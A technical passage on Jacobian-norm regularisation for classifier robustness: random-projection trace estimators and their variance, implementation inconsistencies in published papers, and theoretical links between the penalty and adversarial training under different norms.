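The program has to draw new vectors throughout training. With a fixed v, gradient descent could shrink vJ and leave the rest of the Jacobian large. Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026) point out in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing* that any fixed choice of test vectors fails for some matrix. For example, v = (1, …, 1) adds up the rows of J. In the aligned Jacobian that Walker and colleagues derive for cross-entropy, the rows sum to zero, so this v would give an estimate of zero however steep the logits were. Varga and colleagues also tried projecting onto the correct label,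 which penalises only the correct class's logit, and got slightly lower accuracy than with random projections.

### Hutchinson's trace estimator

The estimator is a special case of a standard method in numerical linear algebra. For any square matrix A, the expected value of $vAv^\top$ is the trace of A if $\mathbb{E}[v^\top v] = I$. This is useful when a program can multiply A by a vector but computing all the entries of A would take too long. Setting A = M gives $vMv^\top = \|vJ\|^2$. *Hutchinson's Estimator is Bad at Kronecker-Trace-Estimation* (2023) credits the mean and variance for random signs, where each component is +1 or −1 with equal probability, to Girard (1987), Hutchinson (1989), and Avron and Toledo (2011). *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* (2020) names the Gaussian version after Girard and the random-sign version after Hutchinson.

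Epperly and colleagues mention Jacobians in machine learning as one application, and warn that such estimates are often accurate only to a few digits. *Randomized Matrix-free Trace and Log-Determinant Estimators* (2016) cites bounds by Roosta-Khorasani and Ascher, under which $6\epsilon^{-2}\log(2/\delta)$ random-sign vectors keep the relative error below ε with probability 1 − δ. For a single example, an error below 10 per cent with 95 per cent probability would take about 2,200 vectors, more than twice the 1,000 backward passes needed to compute the exact norm on ImageNet. The bound is conservative, but a program that needs an accurate norm for one Jacobian may as well compute it exactly. The estimator is useful in training because training averages over many examples and many steps.

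### How noisy one draw is

The noise depends on the distribution of v. Hoffman and colleagues use random unit vectors and compute the variance by integrating over all rotations. A shorter derivation starts from the eigenvalues $m_1, \dots, m_C$ of M, which are the squared singular values of J (with zeros added if J has fewer than C). Because a random direction stays random after a rotation, M can be treated as diagonal, and the estimate is $C \sum_k m_k v_k^2$. For a uniformly random unit vector, $\mathbb{E}[v_k^4] = 3/(C(C+2))$ and $\mathbb{E}[v_k^2 v_l^2] = 1/(C(C+2))$. Squaring the sum, taking the average and subtracting the squared mean gives their formula:

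$$\mathrm{Var}\big(C\,\|vJ\|^2\big) = \frac{2C\,\mathrm{tr}(M^2) - 2\,\|J\|_F^4}{C+2}.$$

Since tr(M²) is never larger than $\|J\|_F^4$, the variance divided by the squared mean is at most

$$\frac{2(C-1)}{C+2}.$$

This bound is 1.5 for ten classes and approaches 2 as C grows, whatever the network or the data. One projection is therefore hardly noisier, relative to the norm, for 1,000 classes than for ten. If the bound grew in proportion to C, the extra noise would offset most of the saving in backward passes.

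For the Jacobian J = diag(3, 1), the squared Frobenius norm is 10 and M = diag(9, 1). A random unit vector at angle φ gives the estimate 2(9 cos²φ + sin²φ) = 10 + 8 cos 2φ, which ranges from 2 to 18 with a variance of 32. Random signs always give 9 + 1 = 10, so their variance is zero. A randomly chosen logit, scaled by √2, gives 18 or 2, for a variance of 64. A Gaussian vector gives 9g₁² + g₂², with a variance of 164.

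Rotating the outputs by 45 degrees leaves the singular values the same, but M becomes a matrix with 5 on the diagonal and 4 elsewhere. Random signs now give 5 + 5 ± 8, which is 18 or 2, while either logit alone gives exactly 10.

| Random vector | Variance of the estimate | J = diag(3, 1) | Outputs rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | $2\,\mathrm{tr}(M^2)$ | 164 | 164 |
| Unit sphere, with factor C | $\big(2C\,\mathrm{tr}(M^2) - 2\|J\|_F^4\big)/(C+2)$ | 32 | 32 |
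| Random signs | $2\big(\mathrm{tr}(M^2) - \sum_k M_{kk}^2\big)$ | 0 | 64 |
| One random logit, scaled by √C | $C\sum_k M_{kk}^2 - \|J\|_F^4$ | 64 | 0 |

*Randomized Matrix-free Trace and Log-Determinant Estimators* gives the formulas for Gaussian vectors and random signs. Random signs have nonzero variance only when some rows of J are not orthogonal to each other, and single logits only when the rows differ in length. Averaged over all rotations of the outputs, the variance for either is exactly that of the sphere, because all three vectors have the same length, √C once the sphere's factor is included. Gaussian vectors always have higher variance than the sphere because their length varies too, but the difference shrinks as C grows. According to *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra*, random signs have the smallest variance among vectors with independent components that satisfy $\mathbb{E}[v^\top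 v] = I$. The components of a unit vector are not independent, so the sphere can have lower variance than random signs, as it does in the last column.

The rotation matters because a real classifier's Jacobian has a particular orientation relative to the logit axes. In the aligned Jacobian for cross-entropy, J has rank one and the correct class's row is C − 1 times as long as each of the others. Rank one is the worst case for the sphere, with a relative variance of 1.5 for ten classes. The relative variance is only 0.38 for random signs, because almost all of M lies in one diagonal entry, and 7.1 for a single random logit. With 1,000 classes, it is 1.99 for the sphere and 0.004 for random signs. Trained networks only partly approach this ideal, and neither Hoffman and colleagues nor Varga and colleagues compare random signs with their own vectors, so any practical advantage of signs is a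 conjecture. Varga and colleagues found that single random logits did worse than Gaussian projections, which fits the calculation.

When J has rank one and C is large, a single estimate from the sphere is below the true value about 68 per cent of the time, and below a hundredth of it about 8 per cent of the time. Occasional large overestimates keep the average correct. Hoffman and colleagues speculate that Jacobians with many classes may have additional structure that lowers the variance. Spreading the singular values over many directions would lower it, but alignment would raise it.

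### Averaging over the batch

Hoffman and colleagues expect the relative error of the penalty to be of order $(n_{\text{proj}}\,|B|)^{-1/2}$, where $n_{\text{proj}}$ is the number of random vectors for each example and $|B|$ is the batch size. For ten classes, a batch of 100 and one projection, the bound on the variance gives a relative standard error of at most √(1.5/100), or about 12 per cent, if all the examples have the same Jacobian norm. Three projections lower this bound to 7 per cent. For ImageNet with batches of 256, the bound with one projection is about 9 per cent.

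They justify the scaling by treating the examples in a batch as nearly independent and identically distributed. Their algorithm draws a separate vector for each example, so for a given batch the projection errors are independent even if the images are similar. But the scaling also requires the examples to have Jacobian norms of similar size. Suppose that 99 of the 100 examples have a squared norm of 1 and the last has a squared norm of 100. That one example contributes about half of the total, and the relative error can reach 62 per cent.

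The TensorFlow code in Varga and colleagues' paper draws one Gaussian vector for the whole batch, so the errors for different examples are not independent. If every example had the same M, the average over 100 examples would be as noisy as a single estimate. Averaging reduces the noise if different examples are steep in different logits, because their average M is then closer to a multiple of the identity.

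All these figures are for the value of the penalty, but training uses its gradient. The variance formula also applies to the gradient, with ∂M/∂θ in place of M, but the bound of 2(C−1)/(C+2) does not, because it requires a matrix with no negative eigenvalues and ∂M/∂θ can have them. For example, if increasing a weight lengthens one row of a two-class Jacobian and shortens the other so that ∂M/∂θ = diag(1, −1), the exact gradient is zero, but the estimated gradient is 2 cos 2φ, which has a variance of 2. *Randomized Numerical Linear Algebra* warns more generally that the variance may not be comparable with the trace for matrices of this kind. No formula therefore guarantees that one projection is enough for training, and the evidence for using one comes from experiments.

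*Hutch++* (2020) describes a more accurate estimator, which uses part of its computation to find the directions in which the matrix M is largest, handles those exactly and applies random vectors to the rest. With m multiplications by M, its relative standard error is at most 4/(m − 2), compared with up to √(2/m) for Gaussian vectors alone. The first bound is lower only from m = 12 onwards, by which point a ten-class problem would already have its exact answer. At m = 100, the bounds are 4 per cent and 14 per cent, and the improvement could help in measuring the Jacobian norm of an ImageNet classifier. A training penalty averages over a batch anyway, so using a hundred multiplications per example would lose the computational saving that random projections are meant to provide.

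### What the estimate does not measure

The estimate is unbiased for the squared Frobenius norm, but its square root is a biased estimate of the norm itself. In the example with J = diag(3, 1), a single random logit gives an estimate of 18 or 2. The square roots are 4.24 and 1.41, which average 2.83, while the true norm is √10 ≈ 3.16. The square root is too low on average whenever the estimate varies. This bias affects penalties that use the unsquared norm, such as the one in Varga and colleagues' formula for the loss, although their code squares the norm.

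The estimate does not give the spectral norm either, so penalising that norm requires a different estimator. For a unit vector v, the length of vJ is at most $\|J\|_2$, so Varga and colleagues interpret it as a lower bound on the spectral norm. The bound is usually loose when there are many classes. If J has rank one and C is 1,000, the average of $\|vJ\|^2$ is a thousandth of the squared spectral norm. Multiplying by C corrects the average for the Frobenius norm, but the result is no longer a lower bound on either squared norm. In the earlier example it can reach 18, although the squared spectral norm is 9.

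Subtracting the mean of v's components from each component before the backward pass makes the logit penalty insensitive to changes that all logits share, because v·z no longer depends on them. The expected value then becomes the squared norm of J with its average row subtracted from every row. This takes no extra pass, but neither Hoffman and colleagues nor Varga and colleagues do it.

### Algorithm 1 and the missing factor of C

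In Algorithm 1, Hoffman and colleagues start from a batch of inputs and the logits that the forward pass has already computed. For each projection, the program takes these steps:

1. It draws a |B|-by-C array of independent standard Gaussian numbers.
2. It divides each row by its length. The Gaussian density depends only on distance from the origin, so each row is now a uniformly random unit vector, one for each example.
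3. It flattens the logits and the random vectors into two lists of |B| × C numbers and takes their dot product, which is the sum of v·z over the batch.
4. It differentiates this one number with respect to all the inputs. The part of the gradient that belongs to an example is that example's vJ.
5. It adds $C\,\|vJ\|^2 / (n_{\text{proj}}\,|B|)$, summed over the examples, to a running total.

After the last projection, the program differentiates the total with respect to the weights. Step 4 can handle the whole batch in a single pass because each example's logits normally depend only on its own input. Batch normalisation breaks this assumption during training because it rescales a layer's values using averages over the batch. The gradient for one image then includes small contributions from the other images' logits, so the estimate no longer strictly reflects each example's own Jacobian.

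The paper's formulas are inconsistent about the factor C. Equation 7, for the expected value, includes it, but Equation 8, for the average over sampled vectors, omits it. Algorithm 1 and Facebook's *jacobian_regularizer*, the PyTorch code that Hoffman and colleagues released, both include it. The code also multiplies by the ½ from the joint loss. A comment in the code gives the random vectors' length as √C, but the function returns unit vectors and a later line multiplies by C. Anyone who changed the function to match the comment would count the factor twice.

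Varga and colleagues are similarly inconsistent. Their projection formula divides the random vector by √C, but their printed code does not. The same λ can therefore give the norm very different weights. The table shows the average weight on $\|J\|_F^2$ when λ = 0.01, with the norm squared in every row.

| Version | Weight | Ten classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues, joint loss with Algorithm 1 | λ/2 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
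| Hoffman and colleagues, joint loss with Equation 8 | λ/(2C) | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |
| Varga and colleagues, printed code | λ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Varga and colleagues, printed formula | λ/C | 0.001 | 0.00001 |

The strongest and weakest versions of the penalty differ by a factor of 20 for ten classes and 2,000 for a thousand. A reader who implements Equation 8 with a λ that Hoffman and colleagues recommend will barely regularise an ImageNet model, and might conclude that the method does not work.

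### Comparisons with the exact penalty, and the cost

Hoffman and colleagues trained a small convolutional network, a modernised LeNet, on MNIST with the exact penalty, with an estimate from one random projection, and with an estimate from three. They used λ = 0.01 and batches of 100, and ran each version five times. Test accuracy and the Jacobian norm on the test set were nearly the same for all three throughout training.

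Varga and colleagues made a similar comparison with 2,000 MNIST training images and ten runs, each on a different random subset. Mean test accuracy was 97.79 per cent with the random projection and 97.76 per cent with the exact logit penalty. The standard deviations across runs were 0.12 and 0.13 points, so if the runs are independent, the 95 per cent interval for the difference is about 0.03 ± 0.12 points. The random projection is therefore unlikely to lose more than about 0.1 points of accuracy on this task. The exact penalty on the softmax probabilities reached 97.63 per cent, and only its difference from the random projection was statistically significant. Varga and colleagues also saw no difference between Gaussian and unit vectors.

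Both experiments use ten classes, and under the two papers' training schedules each image passes through the network about 250 times, so the noise in its penalty can average out. On ImageNet, Hoffman and colleagues trained a network with 1,000 logits for 100 epochs (passes through the training set) and did not run the exact penalty for comparison. Equal Jacobian norms make similar robustness plausible, but neither ten-class experiment compared the resulting networks under attack.

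Walker and colleagues varied the number of projections and the penalty's weight for a fully connected network on MNIST. A single output-side projection gave the best alignment and robustness of the settings they tried. More projections should reduce the noise, so this probably means that noise did not limit the results, rather than that noisier estimates are better.

With one projection, Hoffman and colleagues found that training LeNet on MNIST took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training on a single NVIDIA GP100 processor. The largest increase they saw was about twofold, for ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network, on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10. The overhead depends on the architecture because the second differentiation goes back through both the forward pass and the first backward pass.

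They describe the saving over the exact method as "orders of magnitude", which overstates it for MNIST. According to their code's documentation, the exact calculation takes C times as long as one projection, where C is the number of classes. If one projection adds 0.3 of the time of an ordinary training step, the exact calculation for MNIST's ten classes adds 3 steps' worth. Exact training then takes about 4 times as long as ordinary training and about three times as long as training with one projection. The description fits for 1,000 classes, where the exact penalty would multiply ordinary training time by roughly 300 to 1,000 if each projection adds 0.3 to 1 ordinary steps.

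### Projecting from the input side

The random vector can also be in the input space. If w is a random column vector of length d with $\mathbb{E}[ww^\top] = I$, the same proof gives $\mathbb{E}\,\|Jw\|^2 = \|J\|_F^2$. The product Jw is the rate at which the logits change as the input moves in direction w. Forward-mode differentiation computes it by working from the input to the logits, calculating each layer's value and rate of change together.

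Walker and colleagues describe both versions and prefer the output side. Its backward pass can reuse the records from the forward pass that computes the classification loss, whereas the PyTorch function they consider for the input side runs the network forward again. With Gaussian vectors, the two versions are equally noisy because JJᵀ and JᵀJ have the same non-zero eigenvalues. With unit vectors, the output side has a small advantage when there are fewer classes than input components. For ten classes and 784 pixels, the relative variance is at most 1.5 for the output side and 1.99 for the input side.

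Walker and colleagues see one benefit in the input side, which is that it lets them penalise only the parts of J's rows perpendicular to x, which their theory treats as wasted. To do this, they remove from w its component along x and then compute Jw. But the output side can estimate the same quantity. Since vJ lies in input space, a program can compute it with the usual backward pass, remove its component along x and take the squared length of what remains.

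An approximation without any second differentiation uses noise. Walker and colleagues define

$$R_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x+e) - f(x)\|_2^2,$$

where the components of e are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and standard deviation σ. As σ approaches zero, $R_\sigma$ approaches $\|J\|_F^2$. A program needs two forward passes, one with the noise and one without, followed by ordinary backpropagation to the weights. In a ReLU network, a draw gives exactly $\|Je\|^2/\sigma^2$ if x + e falls in the same linear region as x. With 784 pixels, the noise vector has a typical length of 28σ, so σ has to be much smaller than the distance to the region's boundary. If it is too small, though, the program subtracts two nearly equal sets of logits and loses precision to rounding.

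With larger noise, $R_\sigma$ differs from the Jacobian penalty and is sometimes more informative. The earlier one-dimensional ReLU classifier with τ = 0.01 has zero Jacobian penalty, but it becomes steep at a distance of 0.01 and changes its label at 0.02. With σ = 0.002, noise almost never reaches the steep part, and $R_\sigma$ is about 0.0001. With σ = 0.01, it is about 377, so training would act on a nearby boundary that the derivative at the example does not reveal.

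## Theory linking the penalty to adversarial training

Adversarial training runs an attack at every step, whereas the Jacobian penalty uses only derivatives at the original example. If the attack is small enough, derivatives predict its effect on the loss, so the two methods should have similar effects on a network. However, this prediction uses the gradient of the loss rather than the whole Jacobian. The Jacobian penalty's link to adversarial training is less direct, either as an upper bound on the size of that gradient or as the counterpart of a variant of adversarial training that ignores the labels.

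### The worst-case loss to first order

For a small perturbation δ, the loss at x + δ is approximately $L(x) + \nabla_x L \cdot \delta$. An attacker wants to make the second term as large as possible. With an ℓ2 limit of ε, the best δ points along the gradient and adds $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_2$. With an ℓ∞ limit, the best δ moves every component by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, as FGSM does, and adds $\epsilon\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, where the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. For any norm,

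$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \;\approx\; L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_* .$$

The dual norm $\|g\|_*$ is the largest value of $g \cdot \delta$ over all $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| = 1$. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other.

*A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu and Huang, 2015) derives a family of loss-gradient penalties from a robust-training framework. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves that training on equal parts clean and attacked inputs is equivalent, to first order, to adding $(\epsilon/2)\|\nabla_x L\|_*$ to the loss. Training against ℓ2 attacks then corresponds to double backpropagation, and FGSM training corresponds to an ℓ1 penalty on the loss gradient. However, double backpropagation usually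 squares the gradient norm, which puts more weight on examples with steep losses.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues checked this on small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. Penalising the gradient and training on the matching attack produced nearly the same gradient norms, accuracy and vulnerability at each strength, and training with seven-step PGD gave similar results. They measured vulnerability with perturbations of 0.5 per cent of the pixel range, about a sixth of the common CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, so the agreement holds where a first-order expansion is most likely to be accurate.

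### Why confidence shrinks the loss gradient

For cross-entropy, the loss gradient is $J^\top(p-y)$, so it nearly vanishes on confident, correct predictions even if J is large. When the first of three classes is correct, p − y has length 0.57 for p = (0.6, 0.4, 0) and 0.014 for p = (0.99, 0.01, 0). With the same Jacobian, the squared loss-gradient penalty is 1,600 times smaller in the second case.

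A network can therefore lower the loss-gradient penalty by becoming more confident, without moving the boundary. In the earlier example with logits (3, 1, 0) and Jacobian rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the loss gradient has length 0.321. Tripling the logits and the rows reduces this length to 0.017 and raises the Jacobian penalty from 6 to 54, but leaves the margin at 0.894.

The first-order prediction is also less accurate for the tripled network. At ε = 0.894, where an attacker can just reach the boundary, the predicted worst-case loss is 0.46 for the original network and 0.018 for the tripled one, while the true values are about 0.78 and at least 0.69. Both networks' logits are exactly linear in the input, so the whole error comes from the curvature of the cross-entropy. The loss-gradient penalty is the small-ε limit of adversarial training, and it weakens on confident examples. Adversarial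 training with a larger ε does not weaken in the same way, because the attack reaches inputs at which the network is no longer confident.

Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, prefer to penalise the Jacobian because a small loss makes the loss gradient small even if the network itself is steep. This concern fits an observation by Simon-Gabriel and colleagues that, as training went on, loss-gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on the test images. The network's growing confidence could explain both trends, because it shrinks p − y on examples that the network has fitted but not on those it gets wrong.

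There is also a case for the loss gradient. Up to sign, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues rewrite it as

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k p_k\,(J_k - J_y),$$

an average of the row differences that determine the margin, weighted by the probabilities. A change shared by all logits cancels, and classes that the network considers implausible hardly count, whereas the Jacobian penalty spends effort on both. In the same CIFAR-10 experiments, the Cross-Lipschitz penalty, a close relative of the Jacobian penalty that acts on all row differences equally, gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at high strengths. That result counts against the assumption that a penalty is better simply because it does not fade.

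### The Jacobian penalty as an upper bound

Lemma 1 of Wu and Li starts from the first-order increase in the loss and replaces it with larger quantities until only the Jacobian norm is left. For an ℓ2 attack and cross-entropy, the steps are

$$\epsilon\,\|J^\top(p-y)\|_2 \;\le\; \epsilon\,\|J\|_2\,\|p-y\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt2\,\epsilon\,\|J\|_F \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{2} + \epsilon\,\|J\|_F^2 .$$

The first step uses the definition of the spectral norm. The second uses the fact that p − y has length at most √2 and that the Frobenius norm is at least as large as the spectral norm. The last step applies a ≤ ½ + ½a², with a = √2‖J‖_F, to obtain the squared norm in the penalty.

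For an ℓ∞ attack, the quantity to bound is the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. No entry of p − y exceeds 1 in absolute value, so

$$\epsilon\,\|J^\top(p-y)\|_1 \;\le\; \epsilon \sum_{k,i} |J_{k,i}| = \epsilon\,\|J\|_{1,1} .$$

The matching penalty is therefore the sum of the absolute values of all the entries of J.

Each step can make the bound much looser. Replacing ‖p − y‖ by √2 overstates it a hundredfold when p = (0.99, 0.01, 0). Squaring has little effect on the bound when √2‖J‖_F is near 1, but for an unregularised network with a squared norm of 1,280, it raises the bound from 51ε to 1,280ε.

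The lemma bounds only the first-order approximation, which can be far below the true worst-case loss. If the network is linear throughout the ball of radius ε, the same bound also holds for the true loss, because the logits move by at most ε‖J‖₂ and cross-entropy changes by at most √2 times the distance they move. In the example with ε = 0.894, the bound is 3.27 before the squaring step and 5.98 after it, while the true worst-case loss is 0.78.

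Because the full penalty may be too strong, Wu and Li multiply it by an adjustable factor λ. In their ℓ2 experiments, ε is 0.5 and λε is 0.01 or 0.1, so they train with 2 or 20 per cent of the weight in the lemma. At those weights, the lemma no longer guarantees that the regularised loss is above the adversarial loss. For the one weight they plot, the loss under PGD stays below the regularised loss throughout training. This supports using the penalty as a surrogate, although PGD may miss the worst perturbation.

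### The robust generalisation bound

Because an upper bound on the training loss does not guarantee robustness on new data, Wu and Li bound the difference between the expected surrogate loss (cross-entropy plus the penalty) and its average over n training examples. They mainly use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can fit noise, in the form of random plus and minus signs attached to the training examples.

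They consider only networks whose average squared Jacobian norm on the training set is at most some number $r_2$. The complexity of the penalty term is then at most

$$12\,r_2\,\sqrt{\frac{P}{n}}\left(\sqrt{\left|\log\frac{3R\,\Lambda}{r_2}\right|} + \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\right),$$

where P is the number of weights, R is a limit on their overall size and Λ describes how fast the penalty can change with the weights. A similar formula for the cross-entropy term grows with $\sqrt{r_2}$. It uses the fact that f(x) = J(x)x in a ReLU network without biases, so a small Jacobian also keeps the logits small. Neither formula for the ℓ2 case contains the number of classes explicitly, and depth enters only through the logarithm.

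This class of networks depends on the training data, but the standard theorem applies only to a class fixed in advance. Wu and Li reply that the proof can proceed as if the class were fixed, or that one can choose the largest $r_2$ over all training sets. The first reply is circular. The second fixes $r_2$, but the class still depends on the data because its definition averages over the particular training inputs.

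A further problem is their Lemma 5, which states that the squared Jacobian norm changes at a rate of at most Λ as the weights change, provided that no unit's input is exactly zero. But the penalty jumps when a ReLU unit switches on or off, as Varga and colleagues had noted. For example, at x = (1, 1), a unit max(0, w·x) is on when w = (1, −0.999) and contributes a squared gradient of about 2, but it is off when w = (1, −1.001) and contributes nothing. The unit's input is nonzero in both cases, and the two weight vectors can be made arbitrarily close, so no finite Λ works. The bound on the penalty's complexity therefore lacks a valid proof, at least in this form.

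Even if the bound held, it would be too loose to use. For the MNIST network described below, with about 109,000 weights, 1,000 training images and $r_2 = 3.1$, the penalty's complexity alone adds more than 97 to the bound at λε = 0.1, while a classifier that gives all ten digits equal probability has a loss of 2.3.

*S2O* (2026) restates an alternative bound by Xiao and colleagues, which applies to the adversarial error itself. In that restatement, the complexity term contains the product of the layers' squared spectral norms, with ε added to the maximum input length. The bound avoids the surrogate but brings back the global product of layer norms, which does not use the Jacobian at the data.

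### What the MNIST experiment supports

Wu and Li trained a five-layer fully connected network on 1,000 randomly chosen MNIST digits and tested it on all 10,000 test digits. The table shows their results for the Frobenius penalty and a 20-step ℓ2 PGD attack with ε = 0.5. Accuracies are percentages.

| λε | Squared Jacobian norm | Clean test accuracy | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Robust gap (points) |
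|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,280 | 89.5 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 12.6 |
| 0.01 | 10.3 | 93.3 | 100 | 86.7 | 13.3 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 93.6 | 98.9 | 87.6 | 11.3 |

In Wu and Li's experiment, the entrywise ℓ1 penalty raised robust test accuracy from 70.3 to 88.7 per cent with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03. Higher robust accuracy on the training set accounted for 17.1 of these 18.4 points. The gap between training and test accuracy, which the generalisation theorem is about, shrank by only 1.3 points while the squared norm fell about 400-fold. One would expect a much larger change from a bound that scales with $r_2$ or its square root. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the surrogate argument than for the theorem. It did not include an adversarially trained network, so the results cannot show how closely the surrogate matches adversarial training.

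### Adversarial training as operator norm regularisation

An exact equivalence exists for a different adversarial loss. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, consider an attacker who tries to move the logits as far as possible from their original values, whatever the label. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a multiple of that distance. If the network is linear throughout the allowed ball, the largest distance is

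$$\max_{\|\delta\|_a \le \epsilon} \|f(x+\delta) - f(x)\|_b = \epsilon \max_{\|v\|_a = 1} \|J v\|_b = \epsilon\,\|J\|_{a\to b} .$$

The operator norm $\|J\|_{a\to b}$ is the largest factor by which J can stretch an input change, measured in ℓa for inputs and ℓb for logits. If both are ℓ2, it is the spectral norm. A "data-dependent" penalty uses J at the training examples, unlike a global penalty on the norms of the weight matrices.

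The theorem also equates the attack with the power method, which finds the direction of greatest stretch by repeatedly multiplying a vector by J, then by Jᵀ, and rescaling it. For J = diag(3, 1) and a start at (1, 1), the direction becomes (9, 1) after one round and (81, 1) after two, so it soon points almost exactly along the first axis. The gradient of the logit distance with respect to δ is a multiple of JᵀJδ, so each step of the attack computes the same two products. If the step size is infinite, only the new direction remains after projection back onto the ball, and the two procedures are identical.

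The equivalence requires that:

- the whole ball of radius ε lies in one linear region of the ReLU network;
- the attack's step size goes to infinity;
- the attack maximises the ℓb distance between clean and perturbed logits;
- a and b are each 1, 2 or ∞.

The paper's title is thus broader than its theorem, because standard adversarial training maximises cross-entropy. Roth and colleagues show that a cross-entropy attack alternates forward and backward passes in the same way, but uses p − y instead of Jv as the direction in logit space. The two attacks can differ greatly. Adding (0, 3) to every row of the three-class example leaves the margin at 0.894, but changes the direction of greatest stretch to (0.22, 0.98), along which all three logits rise or fall together. An attacker moving along that line must travel 2.11 to change the label.

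The first condition fails for most practical values of ε, although approximate linearity may be enough. On CIFAR-10, Roth and colleagues measured how far the activations before the last layer departed from their linear approximation. Networks trained adversarially or with a spectral penalty stayed close to linear up to the ε used in training, while ordinary networks did not. The theorem therefore fits a network that is already robust better than it fits one at the start of training.

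*Shortcut Invariance* (2025) adds random noise to a classifier's latent inputs and trains with cross-entropy on the noisy input plus a consistency loss that keeps noisy and clean outputs close. For small noise, the consistency loss becomes a penalty on the Frobenius norm of the full Jacobian, as does the noise-based approximation of Walker and colleagues. The cross-entropy term weights the Jacobian by the loss's curvature matrix, diag(p) − ppᵀ. The trace of this matrix is 0.48 for p = (0.6, 0.4, 0) and 0.02 for p = (0.99, 0.01, 0), so this weighting also shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident. The Frobenius penalty is the small-noise form of a consistency loss with random perturbations, and the spectral penalty is the corresponding form with an ℓ2 attacker.

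### Frobenius or spectral norm

Roth and colleagues do not expect the Frobenius norm to work as well as the spectral norm against iterative ℓ2 attacks, because it controls the largest singular value only indirectly. They wrongly describe the Frobenius norm as the sum of the singular values, when it is the square root of the sum of their squares. Their argument depends only on the norm being an upper bound on the largest singular value, so the error does not affect it.

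The looseness of that bound depends on the network. Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025), in *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, report a ratio of squared Frobenius to squared spectral norm of 32 for an unregularised network on CIFAR-100. This makes the Frobenius norm about 5.7 times the spectral norm, compared with a maximum of 10 times for 100 classes. In the aligned Jacobians of Walker and colleagues, the two norms are equal. Even a constant factor between norms can matter. Varga and colleagues point out that ℓ1 and ℓ2 weight penalties also lie within a constant factor of each other but produce very different networks.

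Roth and colleagues also argue that a loss-gradient penalty protects poorly against iterative attacks, because the penalty corresponds to a single round of the power method. This seems to conflict with the CIFAR-10 results of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, where gradient penalties did about as well as PGD training. Perturbation size may explain the difference. When ε is tiny, p − y hardly changes inside the ε-ball, so a single step finds nearly the best attack on the cross-entropy.

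More rounds do not always help either. Tsyganov and colleagues show that the power method can fail with the ℓ2 norm on inputs and the ℓ∞ norm on outputs. For the matrix diag(2, 1), a random start has about a 0.295 probability of settling on the second axis and returning 1 instead of 2. Because the theorem equates two algorithms, an attack that follows the same steps settles on the same axis.

### Which norm suits which attack

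The table lists what each argument gives for each limit on the perturbation.

| Limit on δ | First-order rise in the loss | Wu and Li's bound on the rise | Largest ℓ2 shift of the logits in a linear region |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | $\epsilon\Vert\nabla_x L\Vert_2$ | $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon\Vert J\Vert_F^2$ | ε times the spectral norm |
| ℓ∞ | $\epsilon\Vert\nabla_x L\Vert_1$ | $\epsilon\Vert J\Vert_{1,1}$ | NP-hard to compute |
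| ℓ1 | $\epsilon\Vert\nabla_x L\Vert_\infty$ | none given | ε times the length of the longest column of J |

The Frobenius norm suits ℓ2 attacks because both use Euclidean length. For an ℓ∞ attack, the relevant norm of a gradient g satisfies

$$\|g\|_2 \;\le\; \|g\|_1 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\|g\|_2 ,$$

and √d is 28 for MNIST. A gradient of length 1 that is concentrated in one pixel has an ℓ1 norm of 1. If the same length is spread evenly over all 784 pixels, each entry is 1/28 and the ℓ1 norm is 28. The Frobenius norm cannot distinguish these gradients, although to first order an ℓ∞ attack does 28 times as much damage with the second. For the 3,072 input values of a CIFAR-10 image, the factor is 55.

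In practice the mismatch may matter less than this range suggests. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of the loss gradient were almost exactly proportional across their CIFAR-10 networks, as expected if the gradient's entries have similar sizes. Lowering one norm then lowers the other, and adjusting λ compensates for the constant of proportionality. But that constant changes with image size. The same paper proves that in randomly initialised ReLU networks the ℓ2 norm of each logit's gradient does not depend on d, while the damage from an ℓ∞ attack grows with √d. When CIFAR-10 images were enlarged from 32 to 256 pixels a side, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew with √d after training, unless the regularisation was strong. Equal Frobenius norms on small and large images therefore do not imply equal ℓ∞ robustness.

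The entrywise ℓ1 norm avoids the factor √d, but the random projection estimator does not extend to it directly. For a Gaussian vector v, the average ℓ1 norm of vJ is √(2/π) times the sum of the column lengths of J, which differs from the sum of absolute entries. The sum of column lengths, multiplied by √2 ε, also bounds the first-order damage of an ℓ∞ attack, and a penalty based on it would need only one backward pass per projection.

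Tsyganov and colleagues cite Roth and colleagues' theorem as motivation for penalising a two-to-infinity norm, the length of the longest row. Their Jacobian is the transpose of J, so each row corresponds to a pixel, and the penalty limits the longest column of J. As the table shows, this matches an ℓ1 attack. FGSM, one of the attacks they use for testing, has an ℓ∞ limit, so the theorem does not explain why their penalty did better than the Frobenius and spectral penalties in those tests.

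### Large perturbations and curvature

On MNIST, adversarial training often uses an ℓ∞ limit of 0.3. A perturbation within that limit can have an ℓ2 length of 8.4, close to that of a typical digit image, which is about 9. A first-order argument does not justify treating a network as linear over that distance.

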